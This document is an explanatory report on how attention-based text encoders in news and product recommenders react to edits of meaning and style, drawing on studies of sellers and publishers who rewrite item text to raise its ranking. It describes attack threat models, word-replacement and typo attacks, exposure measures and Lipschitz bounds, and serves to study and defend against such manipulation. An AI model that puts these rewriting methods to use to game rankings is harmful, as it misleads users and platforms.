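# How attention-based text encoders in recommenders respond to changes of meaning and changes of style

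## Recommenders that read item text, and two kinds of edit

A recommender system is software that picks the few items in a large catalogue that a particular person is most likely to want, such as articles on a news portal, products in a shop or restaurants in a city. In the general form described in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a function scores every pair of user and item, and the system sorts the candidate items by score and shows the user the top few. Traditional systems based the score mainly on who had clicked or bought what. Many current ones also read the item's text, which *EncodeRec* (Hadad, Rabaev and Shapira, 2026) calls a "first-class signal".

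Whoever writes that text can therefore influence the ranking. When a publisher rewords a headline, an input to the scoring function changes, and the article may move up or down the lists of thousands of readers even though neither the article nor the readers have changed. How far it moves depends on what the rewording altered and on how the system turns words into numbers. In *LANCE*, a study of attacks on news recommenders, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that self-attention, a common method for turning words into numbers, makes a recommender more sensitive to changes of meaning than to changes of style. Testing this conjecture requires a clear understanding of how these recommenders work and a usable way to distinguish the two kinds of change.

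### From headline to ranking

The structure of these recommenders is easiest to see in news recommendation. *Neural News Recommendation with Attentive Multi-View Learning* (2019) introduced *NAML*, which has three modules: a news encoder, a user encoder and a click predictor. *NewsReX* (Azevedo, Suzumura and Yasui, 2025) re-implements nine recommenders in one open-source library, and all nine are divided the same way.

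The news encoder is a text encoder that looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word in a headline, processes the sequence, and combines the results into one vector for the whole article by taking a weighted average. Each word's weight, called an attention weight, is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Some recommenders also encode the abstract, the body or the topic category. The text is often very short, so a single word can be a sizeable part of the encoder's input. *PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences against rewritten headlines, cuts every title at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words).

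The user encoder combines the vectors of the articles a person has clicked into one user vector of the same length, so someone who reads mostly about health gets a vector close to those of health stories.

The click predictor then takes the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose vectors have only two entries and a reader's vector is (0.8, 0.1). A headline about coffee and the heart with the vector (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A headline about blood pressure at (0.95, 0.1) scores 0.77, and a football report at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.17, so the blood pressure story ranks first. If the publisher of the coffee story rewords its headline and the vector shifts to (1.0, 0.2), the score rises to 0.82 and the coffee story moves into first place. Vectors in real systems have hundreds of entries, but an edit works in the same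 way.

The word vectors, the attention weights and the rest all come from training on clicks. Azevedo and colleagues pair each clicked article with, by default, four articles that the same reader saw on the same occasion and did not click. If $s^+$ is the score of the clicked article and $s_1^-, \dots, s_N^-$ are the scores of the others, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i^-}}$$

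which shrinks as the clicked article pulls ahead of the rest. Nothing in this formula separates a word that carries the claim from a word that carries the tone. If readers click on exclamation marks, an encoder trained this way can learn to favour exclamation marks. Whether it does so in practice is an empirical matter, and the formula alone gives no reason to expect a preference for meaning.

Some newer systems don't use separate encoders for user and item. TALLRec gives a large language model the titles of products that a user rated highly, along with the title of a candidate product, and asks it a yes-or-no question. The probability of a yes is the score. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks TALLRec and three other recommenders. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues,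 2026) names ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon among the firms that have used language models in recommendation. In designs like TALLRec's, the route from text to score is longer and harder to trace, but the seller's words are still an input.

### New items and stored item vectors

The older alternative to reading text is to give each item an identification number and store a learned vector for it in a table. The vector starts out arbitrary, and training adjusts it to fit the record of clicks and purchases. This works well for a film that thousands of people have rated but fails for a new item, whose vector is still arbitrary because no one has clicked on it. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

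Cold start is the normal condition for news recommenders. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of the articles a deployed news recommender has to rank did not exist when it was trained, so it has little to rely on except their content. Shops have a milder version of this problem with new listings, and Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, give it as a main reason why product recommenders began using text.

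Many product recommenders combine item numbers with item text. Oh and colleagues write the score as a function of three vectors: one for the user, one learned for the item's number, and one computed from the item's description. Editing the description changes only the last of these. The more the score depends on the item-number vector, the less a rewording can change it, and their results fit that expectation. Their strongest attack improved the average position of the target books from 542.5 to 366.0 on a recommender called HybridMF, but only from 550.4 to 514.7 on FDSA, whose score depends heavily on item numbers. They offer this dependence as an intuitive explanation, but did not test it by varying the dependence while holding everything else fixed. The systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the dependence explains the result.

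Text encoders also differ in how much training they have had for recommendation. Hadad and colleagues distinguish frozen encoders, which developers take from a general-purpose language model and use unchanged, from encoders that have been trained further for recommendation. In their example, a general-purpose encoder may give a 50-piece jigsaw puzzle and a 1,000-piece one nearly the same vector because both are puzzles, although they are different products to a parent buying for a four-year-old. Changing "50" to "1,000" in an item's text could therefore barely affect one recommender's ranking but greatly change another's.

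### Semantic and stylistic edits

A semantic edit changes what the text claims or refers to, while a stylistic edit changes the tone, register, wording or punctuation and leaves the claims intact. Both definitions depend on what a competent reader would take from the text, not on how the encoder's output changes. If the size of the encoder's response decided which edits count as semantic, the claim that encoders respond more to meaning would be true by definition.

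Zhao and colleagues illustrate their attack with the headline "New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Benefit Heart Health". Six edits of this headline, invented for this report, show how edits are sorted into the two kinds.

| Edit | Headline after the edit | Effect on the claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Help Heart Health | None | Stylistic |
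| Typo | New Study Suggests Moderate Cofee Consumption May Benefit Heart Health | None | Stylistic |
| Exclamation mark | New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Benefit Heart Health! | None | Stylistic |
| Register | Coffee in moderation might do your heart some good, a new study suggests | None | Stylistic |
| Negation | New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Not Benefit Heart Health | Puts the benefit in doubt | Semantic |
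| Swapped organ | New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Benefit Liver Health | Concerns a different organ | Semantic |

The number of words an edit changes is a poor guide to whether it changes meaning or style. The change of register rewrites most of the sentence but keeps the finding, while the swap from heart to liver replaces one word in ten and changes the finding. This matters because some studies limit attackers by counting words. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) gives 10 per cent of an item's tokens as an example of such a cap. If the cap were counted in words, it would just allow the organ swap but rule out the harmless change of register. The study also requires a minimum similarity between the old text and the new, although similarity scores are also imperfect tests of meaning.

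The typo shows the opposite mismatch. A reader easily recognises "Cofee" as "Coffee", so the edit is stylistic. But an encoder may not know the misspelt word, or may split it into odd fragments, and the vector may change a lot. Two of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues try rely on this, one by introducing typos and the other by inserting punctuation marks.

Chen and colleagues train recommenders on pairs of headlines that are supposed to say the same thing, so they needed a definite test of whether a rewrite preserves meaning. They check that each rewrite keeps the original's entities, events, quantities, temporal qualifications and attribution, and some of their instructions to the rewriting model also require it to preserve uncertainty. The rewrite that swaps the organ fails the check on entities. Negation is not listed separately, but the check on events should catch it.

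The list helps with harder cases, the first of which is the other half of Zhao and colleagues' illustration. The attacker turns the coffee headline into "New Discovery: Drinking Coffee Can Save Your Heart!" This changes the claim as well as the tone. The new headline drops "moderate", the only indication of quantity. A study that suggests something becomes a discovery, which removes both the attribution and the hedge. "May benefit" becomes "can save", which promises a larger effect with more confidence. Only the exclamation mark and the familiar "your" are purely stylistic. Zhao and colleagues define a textual attack as a rewrite that gains exposure while the content stays similar, and whether this headline qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "similar". Under the definitions above, an edit that changes both tone and claim is semantic, because a reader who trusts the new headline comes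 away believing something different.

Sentiment is harder still to classify, because changing it can change either the style or the meaning. "Quitting a Moderate Coffee Habit May Cost Your Heart a Benefit, New Study Suggests" is gloomier than the original but reports more or less the same finding. "New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Harm Heart Health" is also gloomier, but reports the opposite finding. Researchers who ask a language model for a "negative" version of a headline may get either kind. Unless they check the outputs, they cannot tell whether the recommender responded to the mood or to the claim.

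A recommender can also have good reason to respond to style. Chen and colleagues note that writing style can carry information about what a reader prefers, and they cite earlier news recommenders that match readers to styles as well as to events. Someone who always clicks on dry, factual headlines may be well served by a system that has learned this preference. Responding to style becomes a problem when a publisher adopts a style because the system favours it.

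### Who edits, and when

Security researchers begin from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. For promotion attacks, in which someone edits an item's text so that the recommender ranks it higher for many users, the threat model is modest. Oh and colleagues imagine a dishonest seller on a shopping site. She can rewrite the descriptions of her own products. She cannot alter their prices or pictures, touch anyone else's listing, create users or purchases, or change the recommender, whose training is over and whose parameters are fixed. She does not know which text encoder it uses, but she can collect product descriptions from public web pages. If $\Theta(u, i, T_i)$ is the score that the system gives item $i$ with description $T_i$ for user $u$, she wants a new description $\hat{T}_i$ such that

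$$\Theta(u, i, T_i) < \Theta(u, i, \hat{T}_i) \quad \text{for every user } u,$$

while the new description stays close in meaning to the old one. No real attack succeeds for every user, so the experiments report averages.

The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study is a news publisher with the same powers. Chen and colleagues point out that once a headline has changed, the new version appears wherever the system uses that article, including the histories of people who have already read it. The edit can therefore shift some user vectors as well as the article's vector.

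The number of items under attack varies between studies. Oh and colleagues target 1 per cent of the catalogue and Zhang and colleagues 10 per cent, while Chen and colleagues replace 300 headlines at once in a catalogue of 42,416. None of these studies quite matches the case of one seller with one product, and when an attack promotes a tenth of all items, those items also compete with each other.

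Attacks differ most in what the attacker knows about the recommender under attack, called the victim. With white-box access, she has the victim's parameters and can calculate how any change in the text would affect the score. Outsiders rarely have this access, and Oh and colleagues' realistic example is a platform that attacks its own system to estimate the worst that could happen. With black-box access, the parameters are hidden, but in Oh and colleagues' version the attacker can obtain a ranked list or the rank of a particular item. She may use these observations to train a surrogate model that imitates the victim, then attack the surrogate with white-box methods. Black-box attacks vary widely in how much feedback they need from the victim. Several of the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study query it dozens of times for each title, which a platform could notice or limit. Zhao and colleagues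 collect rankings for a separate set of 3,000 articles beforehand and need no feedback on the articles they promote.

The usual assumption is that the edit comes after training, but there are exceptions. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker rewrites descriptions that the system will later retrain on, to promote unpopular items or demote popular ones. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation* (2022), the attacker alters articles that users have already viewed to promote a different one. Because such attacks change what the recommender learns, they provide less evidence about how a trained encoder responds to an edit.

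Before text became so important, the standard way to cheat a recommender was a fake-user attack, also called a shilling attack. The attacker registers many accounts that rate the target item highly and rate other items so as to look ordinary, hoping that the recommender will learn from these ratings when it is next trained. Oh and colleagues argue that convincing fake users are costly to generate and that fraud detection often finds them. By contrast, platforms invite sellers to reword their own listings.

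Zhang and colleagues compare the two routes on RecFormer, a recommender that works from item titles. They measure success by exposure, the share of users whose top-50 list contains the target item. If an item appears in the lists of 46 out of 10,000 users, its exposure is 0.0046. If an edit raises that to 284 users, its exposure becomes 0.0284, roughly six times as high. These values are close to the averages they report for beauty products before and after an attack that replaces a few words in each title.

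In the comparison with fake-user attacks on sports products, the unedited items had an exposure of 0.00289. Four kinds of fake-user attack barely changed it (0.00283 to 0.00299), while the word-replacement attack raised it to 0.01074. This result comes from a system built around text, where fake ratings have little to act on, so it does not show that fake users are harmless to recommenders that rely on stored item vectors. Zhang and colleagues also describe fake-user attacks as generally more disruptive to recommendation quality than the word-replacement attack, but their table only partly supports this. On toys, the word-replacement attack reduced accuracy the least of the five attacks, by their ranking measure, but on sports and beauty products it reduced accuracy more than most of the fake-user attacks did.

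### Measures and data

Papers define exposure differently. Chen and colleagues use the word to mean the average number of target articles in a user's top 50. With 300 targets, an exposure of 0.12 means about one target for every eight readers, so each target appears in the top 50 of 0.0004 of users on average. Zhao and colleagues define exposure as a proportion of users, but their figures are close to fifty times the share of top-50 places that the targets occupy, which fits a count better than a proportion. Exposure figures from news and from shopping should therefore be converted before they are compared.

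Predicted rank is the target item's average position across users, where 1 is the top of the list (some studies start from 0) and lower is better for the item. It registers movement that exposure misses, including movement too far down the list for most readers to see. Zhao and colleagues compare an article that climbs from position 100 to 60 with one that climbs from 50 to 10. Both gain 40 places, but hardly anyone scrolls far enough to see the first. In their tests, an unedited target article sat at about position 21,000 on average. An attack can lift such an article by two thousand places and still leave it invisible to most readers, so predicted rank should be read alongside exposure.

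Two more measures concern the quality of the rewritten text. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower values for more predictable text. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. A value of 100 is equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity also depends on the language model and the genre, so comparisons mean little outside a single study and kind of text. Zhang and colleagues report about 2,159 for unedited titles of sports products, which tend to be strings of brands, sizes and colours, while Zhao and colleagues report about 257 for unedited news headlines.

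BERTScore estimates how similar two texts are. It uses a language model to give each token a vector that reflects its context, pairs each token in one text with the closest token in the other, and averages the similarities of the pairs. Researchers use it to argue that a rewrite has kept the meaning of the original. Oh and colleagues report values around 0.8 for their rewritten descriptions, and Zhao and colleagues report about 0.65 for their rewritten news.

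Most of the experiments use two datasets. MIND is a public record of which articles Microsoft News readers saw and clicked in late 2019. The version that Zhao and colleagues use has 94,057 users and 65,238 articles. The Amazon review data pairs product titles and descriptions with customers' ratings and reviews, and researchers usually use one product category at a time, such as books or electronics.

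## How attention turns a text into a vector

An attention-based text encoder represents an item as a weighted average of its word vectors, and it computes the weights from the words themselves. Adding or replacing a word therefore brings a new vector into the average and can also change the weights of all the other words. This change in weights makes the encoder hard to predict, because a word that adds nothing to the text's meaning can still take weight away from the words that convey it.

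*Neural News Recommendation with Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced NRMS, a news recommender that is a compact example of the mechanism. Its news encoder takes only the headline as input and has three layers.

### The three layers of NRMS

The first layer looks up a vector of 300 numbers for each word. The vectors start from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors. At this stage a word has the same vector in every headline, so "Rockets" gets the same one in a basketball report as in a story about a space launch.

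The second layer, multi-head self-attention, gives each word a new vector that depends on the rest of the headline. It consists of 16 "heads" that do the same calculation with different learned parameters. Let $e_1, \dots, e_M$ be the vectors of the $M$ words. To find the new vector for word $i$, a head compares that word with each word $j$ in the headline, including itself, and turns the comparisons into weights:

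$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_i^\top Q\, e_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp(e_i^\top Q\, e_m)}$$

Here $Q$ is a matrix of learned numbers that determines which pairs of words get a high value. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. This combination of steps is the softmax function. The head then averages the word vectors with these weights and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix, $V$:

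$$h_i = V \sum_{j=1}^{M} \beta_{ij}\, e_j$$

Each of the 16 heads produces 16 numbers per word, and joining these outputs end to end gives the word a contextual vector of 256 numbers. In the headline "Rockets Ends 2018 with a Win", a head with a suitable $Q$ can mix some of the vector for "Win" into the one for "Rockets", although four words separate them.

The third layer, additive attention, reduces the contextual vectors to a single vector for the headline. It first gives each word a raw number, or logit:

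$$a_j = q \cdot \tanh(W h_j + b)$$

The matrix $W$, the vector $b$ and the "query" vector $q$ are all learned, and $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Softmax turns the logits into attention weights, and the headline's vector $r$ is the weighted average:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(a_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp(a_m)}, \qquad r = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j\, h_j$$

The query is the same for every reader and every headline. Training on clicks shapes it, so a high weight means that emphasising words of this kind helped to predict clicks in the training data. (Whether it also shows that the word is important to a particular score is a separate and disputed matter.)

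Wu and colleagues tested NRMS on a month of MSN News logs from 10,000 users. They report an AUC of 0.6275 for NRMS and 0.6102 for the best of eight other systems. AUC is the chance that a system scores a clicked article above an unclicked one, so guessing would give 0.5. They also found that self-attention and additive attention each improved accuracy, and that using both worked best.

NRMS has no information about the positions of words in a headline, though Wu and colleagues mention adding it in future work. Shuffling the words leaves each word's contextual vector and weight unchanged, so the weighted average is the same. "Coffee Beats Tea for Heart Health" and "Tea Beats Coffee for Heart Health" therefore have the same vector and the same score for every reader, whatever the training data. These headlines make opposite claims, so an encoder built on self-attention can be completely insensitive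 to a change of meaning.

### How an edit moves the score

Since $r$ is a weighted average, the score of a headline for a reader with user vector $u$ is a weighted average too:

$$s = u \cdot r = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, (u \cdot h_j)$$

The word score $u \cdot h_j$ is the score that the headline would get if word $j$ had all the weight. A headline gets a high score for a reader when the words with high weights also have high word scores.

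Suppose an editor replaces word $j$, which changes its contextual vector from $h_j$ to $h'_j$, while its logit and the vectors of the other words stay the same. The weights then stay the same as well, and the score changes by

$$\Delta s = \alpha_j\, (u \cdot h'_j - u \cdot h_j)$$

The size of the change depends on how much weight the word has and how differently the old and new words suit this reader. Replacing a word with a high weight has little effect if the new word has the same word score.

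In practice the logit usually changes too, because the encoder calculates it from $h_j$. Raising one logit raises that word's weight and lowers all the others in proportion. In symbols, the derivative of $\alpha_i$ with respect to $a_j$ is $\alpha_j(1 - \alpha_j)$ if $i = j$ and $-\alpha_i \alpha_j$ otherwise. Multiplying by the word scores and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j} = \alpha_j\, (u \cdot h_j - u \cdot r)$$

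Giving a word more weight raises the headline's score only if the word's own score is above the headline's current score. Giving more weight to a word that means little to the reader lowers the headline's score, because it leaves less weight for the other words.

The derivative describes small changes. For an added word there is an exact formula. If the new word receives the weight $w$ and the contextual vectors of the old words don't change, the old words share the remaining $1 - w$ in their previous proportions, so

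$$s' = (1 - w)\, s + w\, (u \cdot h_{\text{new}})$$

Like the formula for training on clicks, these formulas contain no term for meaning. A stylistic edit has a small effect if the encoder has learned to give the changed words low weights, or to give the new words word scores close to those of the words they replace. Otherwise, the effect is large.

### A four-word headline

The headline "Coffee may protect heart" is short enough to work through by hand. The numbers below are invented, and the example leaves out the self-attention layer, so each word's vector depends only on that word. In this example, the reader is interested in coffee and heart health.

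| Word | Logit | Attention weight | Word score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 0.399 | 1.0 | 0.399 |
| may | 0 | 0.054 | 0 | 0 |
| protect | 1 | 0.147 | 0.2 | 0.029 |
| heart | 2 | 0.399 | 0.8 | 0.320 |

The contributions add up to a score of 0.748. The next table gives the score after each of four edits. Its last column shows the result if the encoder ignored the logits and gave every word the same weight.

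| Edit | Kind | Score with attention | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.748 | 0.500 |
| Synonym for "may" (logit 0, word score 0.1) | Stylistic | 0.754 | 0.525 |
| Synonym for "may" (logit 2, word score 0.1) | Stylistic | 0.586 | 0.525 |
| Another organ for "heart" (logit 2, word score 0.1) | Semantic | 0.469 | 0.325 |
| Added exclamation mark (logit 3, word score 0) | Stylistic | 0.359 | 0.400 |

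The first synonym and the change of organ both fit Zhao and colleagues' conjecture. "May" has little weight, so replacing it with a neutral synonym raises the headline's score by only 0.005. "Heart" has a high weight and a high word score, and changing the organ lowers the headline's score by 0.280.

Adding the exclamation mark lowers the score more than changing the organ does, even though it leaves the claim unchanged. Its logit of 3 gives it 52 per cent of the weight, and "Coffee" and "heart" each drop from 40 per cent to 19. The second synonym has a similar but smaller effect. It suits the reader as well as the first one does, but its higher logit takes weight from the words the reader cares about.

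With equal weights, the change of organ causes the largest drop, and the exclamation mark causes a drop of only 0.100. In this example, a plain average is therefore more sensitive to meaning than to style, while attention is more sensitive to style.

This result depends on the exclamation mark's logit. At a logit of 0, the mark would get 5 per cent of the weight and the score would only fall to 0.710. At a logit of about 2.4, the mark would lower the score as much as the change of organ does. A real encoder could give the mark a logit above or below 2.4, and some recommenders strip out punctuation before encoding, in which case the mark would have no effect. The $\tanh$ in the formula prevents any logit from exceeding the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $q$, but $q$ has 200 entries in NRMS, so this limit can be far above 3.

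To promote an item, a seller needs a word with both a high logit and a word score above the headline's current score. If the exclamation mark had a word score of 1.5, perhaps because this reader tends to click on excited headlines, adding it would raise the headline's score from 0.748 to 1.140. Attention alone therefore does not guarantee that an encoder will be insensitive to style, and any such insensitivity has to be learned.

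### How self-attention spreads an edit

With the self-attention layer back in place, the contextual vector of "Coffee" contains some of the vector for "heart", so changing "heart" changes both. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derive how a small change in any word vector affects the output of the layer. Suppose word $m$ changes from $e_m$ to $e_m + \delta$. For one head in the notation used above, their expression gives the change in the contextual vector of another word $i$ as approximately

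$$\delta h_i \approx \beta_{im}\, V \left[\, \delta + (e_i^\top Q\, \delta)\,(e_m - \bar{e}_i) \,\right]$$

where $\bar{e}_i$ is the average that the head had formed for word $i$ before the edit. The first term in the brackets is the change itself, which passes into word $i$'s average. The second term arises because the edit also alters how strongly the head links the two words, and so how much of $e_m$ the average contains. Both terms are proportional to $\beta_{im}$. If word $i$ gave no weight to word $m$ before, a small change in $m$ doesn't reach it. The edited word's own vector has a further term, because the edit changes that word's comparisons with all the others.

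The result is that a word's influence on the score can differ greatly from its attention weight in the last layer. Suppose that a single head gives each word in the four-word headline 70 per cent of its own vector and 10 per cent of each of the other three, and that these proportions stay fixed. The logits in the last layer are also the same as before. The original vector of word $m$ then enters the headline's vector with a total weight of

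$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, \beta_{im}$$

For "may" this is 0.132, more than double its attention weight of 0.054. For "heart" it is 0.340, slightly less than its attention weight of 0.399. Replacing "may" with the neutral synonym now changes the score by 0.013 instead of 0.005, and replacing "heart" with the other organ changes it by 0.238 instead of 0.280. Mixing has narrowed the gap between the effects of the stylistic and semantic edits, but the semantic edit still has a much larger effect.

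Other mixing patterns can make the encoder less sensitive to style. Suppose the exclamation mark's contextual vector consists of 45 per cent "Coffee", 45 per cent "heart" and only 10 per cent its own vector, while the four words remain unmixed. The mark's word score becomes 0.81 instead of 0, and the headline's score after the edit is 0.781 instead of 0.359. The mark still has more than half of the weight, but its vector now mostly represents the topic. So a high attention weight on a punctuation mark doesn't necessarily mean that the mark has much effect on the ranking.

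The approximation above holds for small changes, but replacing a word is often a large change. Finding the exact effect of a replacement requires running the encoder on both versions of the text, as attackers and researchers do.

### NAML and BERT-type encoders

NAML, the recommender from *Neural News Recommendation with Attentive Multi-View Learning*, uses the same additive attention in a different arrangement. It encodes the title and the body separately, each with its own query, and represents the topic category and subcategory by learned vectors that it looks up by number. A further attention layer weights these parts, called views, and averages them:

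$$r = \alpha_t r_t + \alpha_b r_b + \alpha_c r_c + \alpha_{sc} r_{sc}$$

The subscripts stand for title, body, category and subcategory. A headline edit changes only $r_t$ among the view vectors, so if the weights stay fixed, the change in the article's score is the change in the title's own score multiplied by $\alpha_t$. For example, if the title has a weight of 0.2, an edit that lowers its own score by 0.280 lowers the article's score by 0.056. The weights can also change, because the encoder computes the title's logit from $r_t$. The derivative derived earlier then applies with views in place of words. A higher $\alpha_t$ raises the article's score only if the new title on its own scores higher with the reader than the whole article does.

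In the experiments with NAML, the category had the highest average weight, followed by the body and then the title, whose weight was small for many articles. A publisher who can only reword the headline would therefore tend to have less influence over NAML than over NRMS, where the headline is the only input. A publisher who can also edit the body has much more text to work with, because bodies average about 731 words and titles about 11.

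NAML also differs from NRMS in how it gives words context. It uses a convolutional network instead of self-attention between words, and calculates each word's contextual vector from a three-word window. Replacing one word can therefore change at most three contextual vectors, whereas in NRMS it can change all of them. The window also preserves local word order, so NAML can tell "Coffee Beats Tea" from "Tea Beats Coffee".

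More recent systems often replace the word vectors and the self-attention layer with BERT or a similar language model, already trained on large amounts of general text. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each and represents each token by 768 numbers. Each layer combines self-attention with a small network that processes every token separately. BERT also adds information about each token's position, so unlike NRMS it can distinguish two headlines that contain the same words in a different order. *Prompt Learning for News Recommendation* (2023) reports that replacing only the news encoder of NRMS with BERT increased the AUC on the MIND data from 0.656 to 0.686, which gives a rough idea of the benefit.

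BERT produces one vector per token, and these must be combined into a single vector for the text. *Empowering News Recommendation with Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes a design that keeps the additive attention layer on top of BERT to do this. The formulas for the last step of NRMS stay the same, but the contextual vectors now come from BERT.

Mean pooling instead gives each of the $n$ tokens the same weight, $1/n$. This step uses no logits, so no single token can take half of the weight. An exclamation mark added to a headline of ten tokens gets a weight of $1/11$. The mark can still have a larger effect by changing the vectors of the other tokens inside BERT, so this weight limits only its direct contribution.

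First-token pooling is the opposite extreme. BERT inserts a special marker before the text, and the encoder keeps only the marker's final vector, so every real word has a weight of zero in this last step. The words affect the result only through the self-attention layers, which mix them into the marker's vector. The simple formula for replacing a word therefore doesn't help, because the whole effect is indirect.

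### Mathematical bounds on self-attention

A function's Lipschitz constant measures its stability. If the constant is $K$, changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most $K$ times that distance. A small constant for a text encoder would guarantee that small changes in the word vectors cause only small changes in the item's vector. Such constants are useful in certified defences because the guarantee covers every attack that stays within a given distance.

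Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that if inputs can be arbitrarily large, there is no upper limit on how much the output of standard self-attention can change per unit of change in its input. To illustrate their argument, suppose three words are represented by the numbers 0, $t$ and $-t$, and two words are compared by multiplying their values. The first word's product with every word is 0, so all three get the same weight, and its output is their average, 0. If the first word moves slightly above 0, its product with the second word becomes positive and its product with the third negative, so weight shifts towards $t$. The output rises at a rate of $(1 + 2t^2)/3$ per unit of movement. This rate is 1 for $t = 1$ and 67 for $t = 10$, and it grows without limit as $t$ increases. The output is more sensitive when the other words are further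 apart because a small shift of weight then changes the average more.

Arbitrarily large inputs don't occur in a trained recommender. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the real input space is finite and therefore bounded. NRMS takes its word vectors from a finite table, so their length can't exceed that of the longest vector in the table. In BERT, normalisation layers rescale the vectors between layers, which bounds their length. The practical question is therefore how large the constant is for bounded inputs.

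Castin and colleagues answer this for a text of $n$ tokens whose vectors have a length of at most $R$. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of one self-attention head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\, \|V\| \, \sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n + 1) + n}$$

where $A$ is the matrix that compares tokens (the role of $Q$ in NRMS), and the double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For fixed parameters this grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. They also show that the growth rate can't be improved for texts of realistic length, because some inputs reach it.

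Castin and colleagues measured the local constant, the sensitivity around one particular input, on ordinary text, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news stories. In BERT it grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so a text of 100 tokens is about 1.8 times as sensitive as a text of 10, compared with 3.2 times in the worst case. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it grew at close to $\sqrt{n}$. A pretrained GPT-2, another language model, sometimes exceeded that rate on ordinary text, apparently because the token vectors in longer passages had larger norms.

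The Lipschitz bound is far too loose to be useful for a headline. Castin and colleagues report a lower bound on $\|A\| R^2$ of the order of 100 to 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. In a rough calculation with the value 100 and a headline of 30 tokens, the Lipschitz bound is about $1{,}900\,\|V\|$. But each output vector is $V$ times an average of the inputs, so it can't move by more than $2R\,\|V\|$, and all 30 together can't move by more than about $11R\,\|V\|$. The Lipschitz bound improves on this limit only for edits that move the inputs by less than 0.6 per cent of $R$, and replacing a word normally moves its vector much further.

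The theory is more useful for explaining where the sensitivity comes from. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) relates it to how tokens distribute their attention. If each of $N$ tokens spreads its weight evenly, the matrix of weights has a norm of about 1. If they all put their weight on the same token, the norm rises to $\sqrt{N}$, because a change to that token affects all $N$ outputs. Castin and colleagues likewise find that the sensitivity comes within a constant factor of their upper limit when a fixed share of the tokens attend to a single other token. A headline in which most words attend to one name or punctuation mark is therefore more sensitive to an edit of that token.

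The constants above apply to the combined movement of all the output vectors, so how far the text vector moves also depends on how the encoder pools them. With mean pooling, the average of $n$ vectors moves by at most their combined movement divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which cancels the growth with length. If the encoder instead uses additive attention that concentrates on one word, hardly any of that growth cancels, and changes in the attention weights can add further movement.

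Kim and colleagues also propose a version of self-attention that has a Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. It compares two words by the distance between their vectors instead of their product, and it requires some of the learned matrices to be equal. The bound still grows with the length of the text, $N$, as $\sqrt{N} \log N$ for the usual measure of distance. In their test on predicting text character by character, the change reduced accuracy only slightly. Standard models still use ordinary self-attention, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes as having local bounds but no global one.

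None of these results separates style from meaning. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change in proportion to how far an edit moves the word vectors, regardless of direction. This would support the conjecture only if stylistic edits moved the vectors less than semantic edits do, which depends on the word vectors and not on self-attention. The bounds also compare texts with the same number of tokens, so as they stand they don't cover an added exclamation mark or a headline rewritten at a different length.

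### Self-attention compared with recurrent networks

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) concluded from experiments in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* that self-attention makes models harder to fool. They compared BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in order and carries a running memory. They also trained a three-layer BERT from scratch to separate the effect of the architecture from that of pre-training. The models classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Each attack replaced one word in each of 100 reviews that all the models had classified correctly, and succeeded on a review if the model's answer changed.

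| How the attack chooses the edit | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word, replaced at random | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Any word, replaced by a listed synonym | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| The word with the lowest attention | 16% | 11% | 32% |
| The word with the highest attention | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| The word that matters most to the output, with a similarity limit on the new sentence | 78% | 50% | 53% |

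BERT was the most robust model in every row. Hsieh and colleagues describe both self-attentive models as consistently more robust than the LSTM, but the evidence is less uniform for BERT without pre-training. Replacing the word that received the least attention fooled this model twice as often as the LSTM was fooled (32 per cent against 16).

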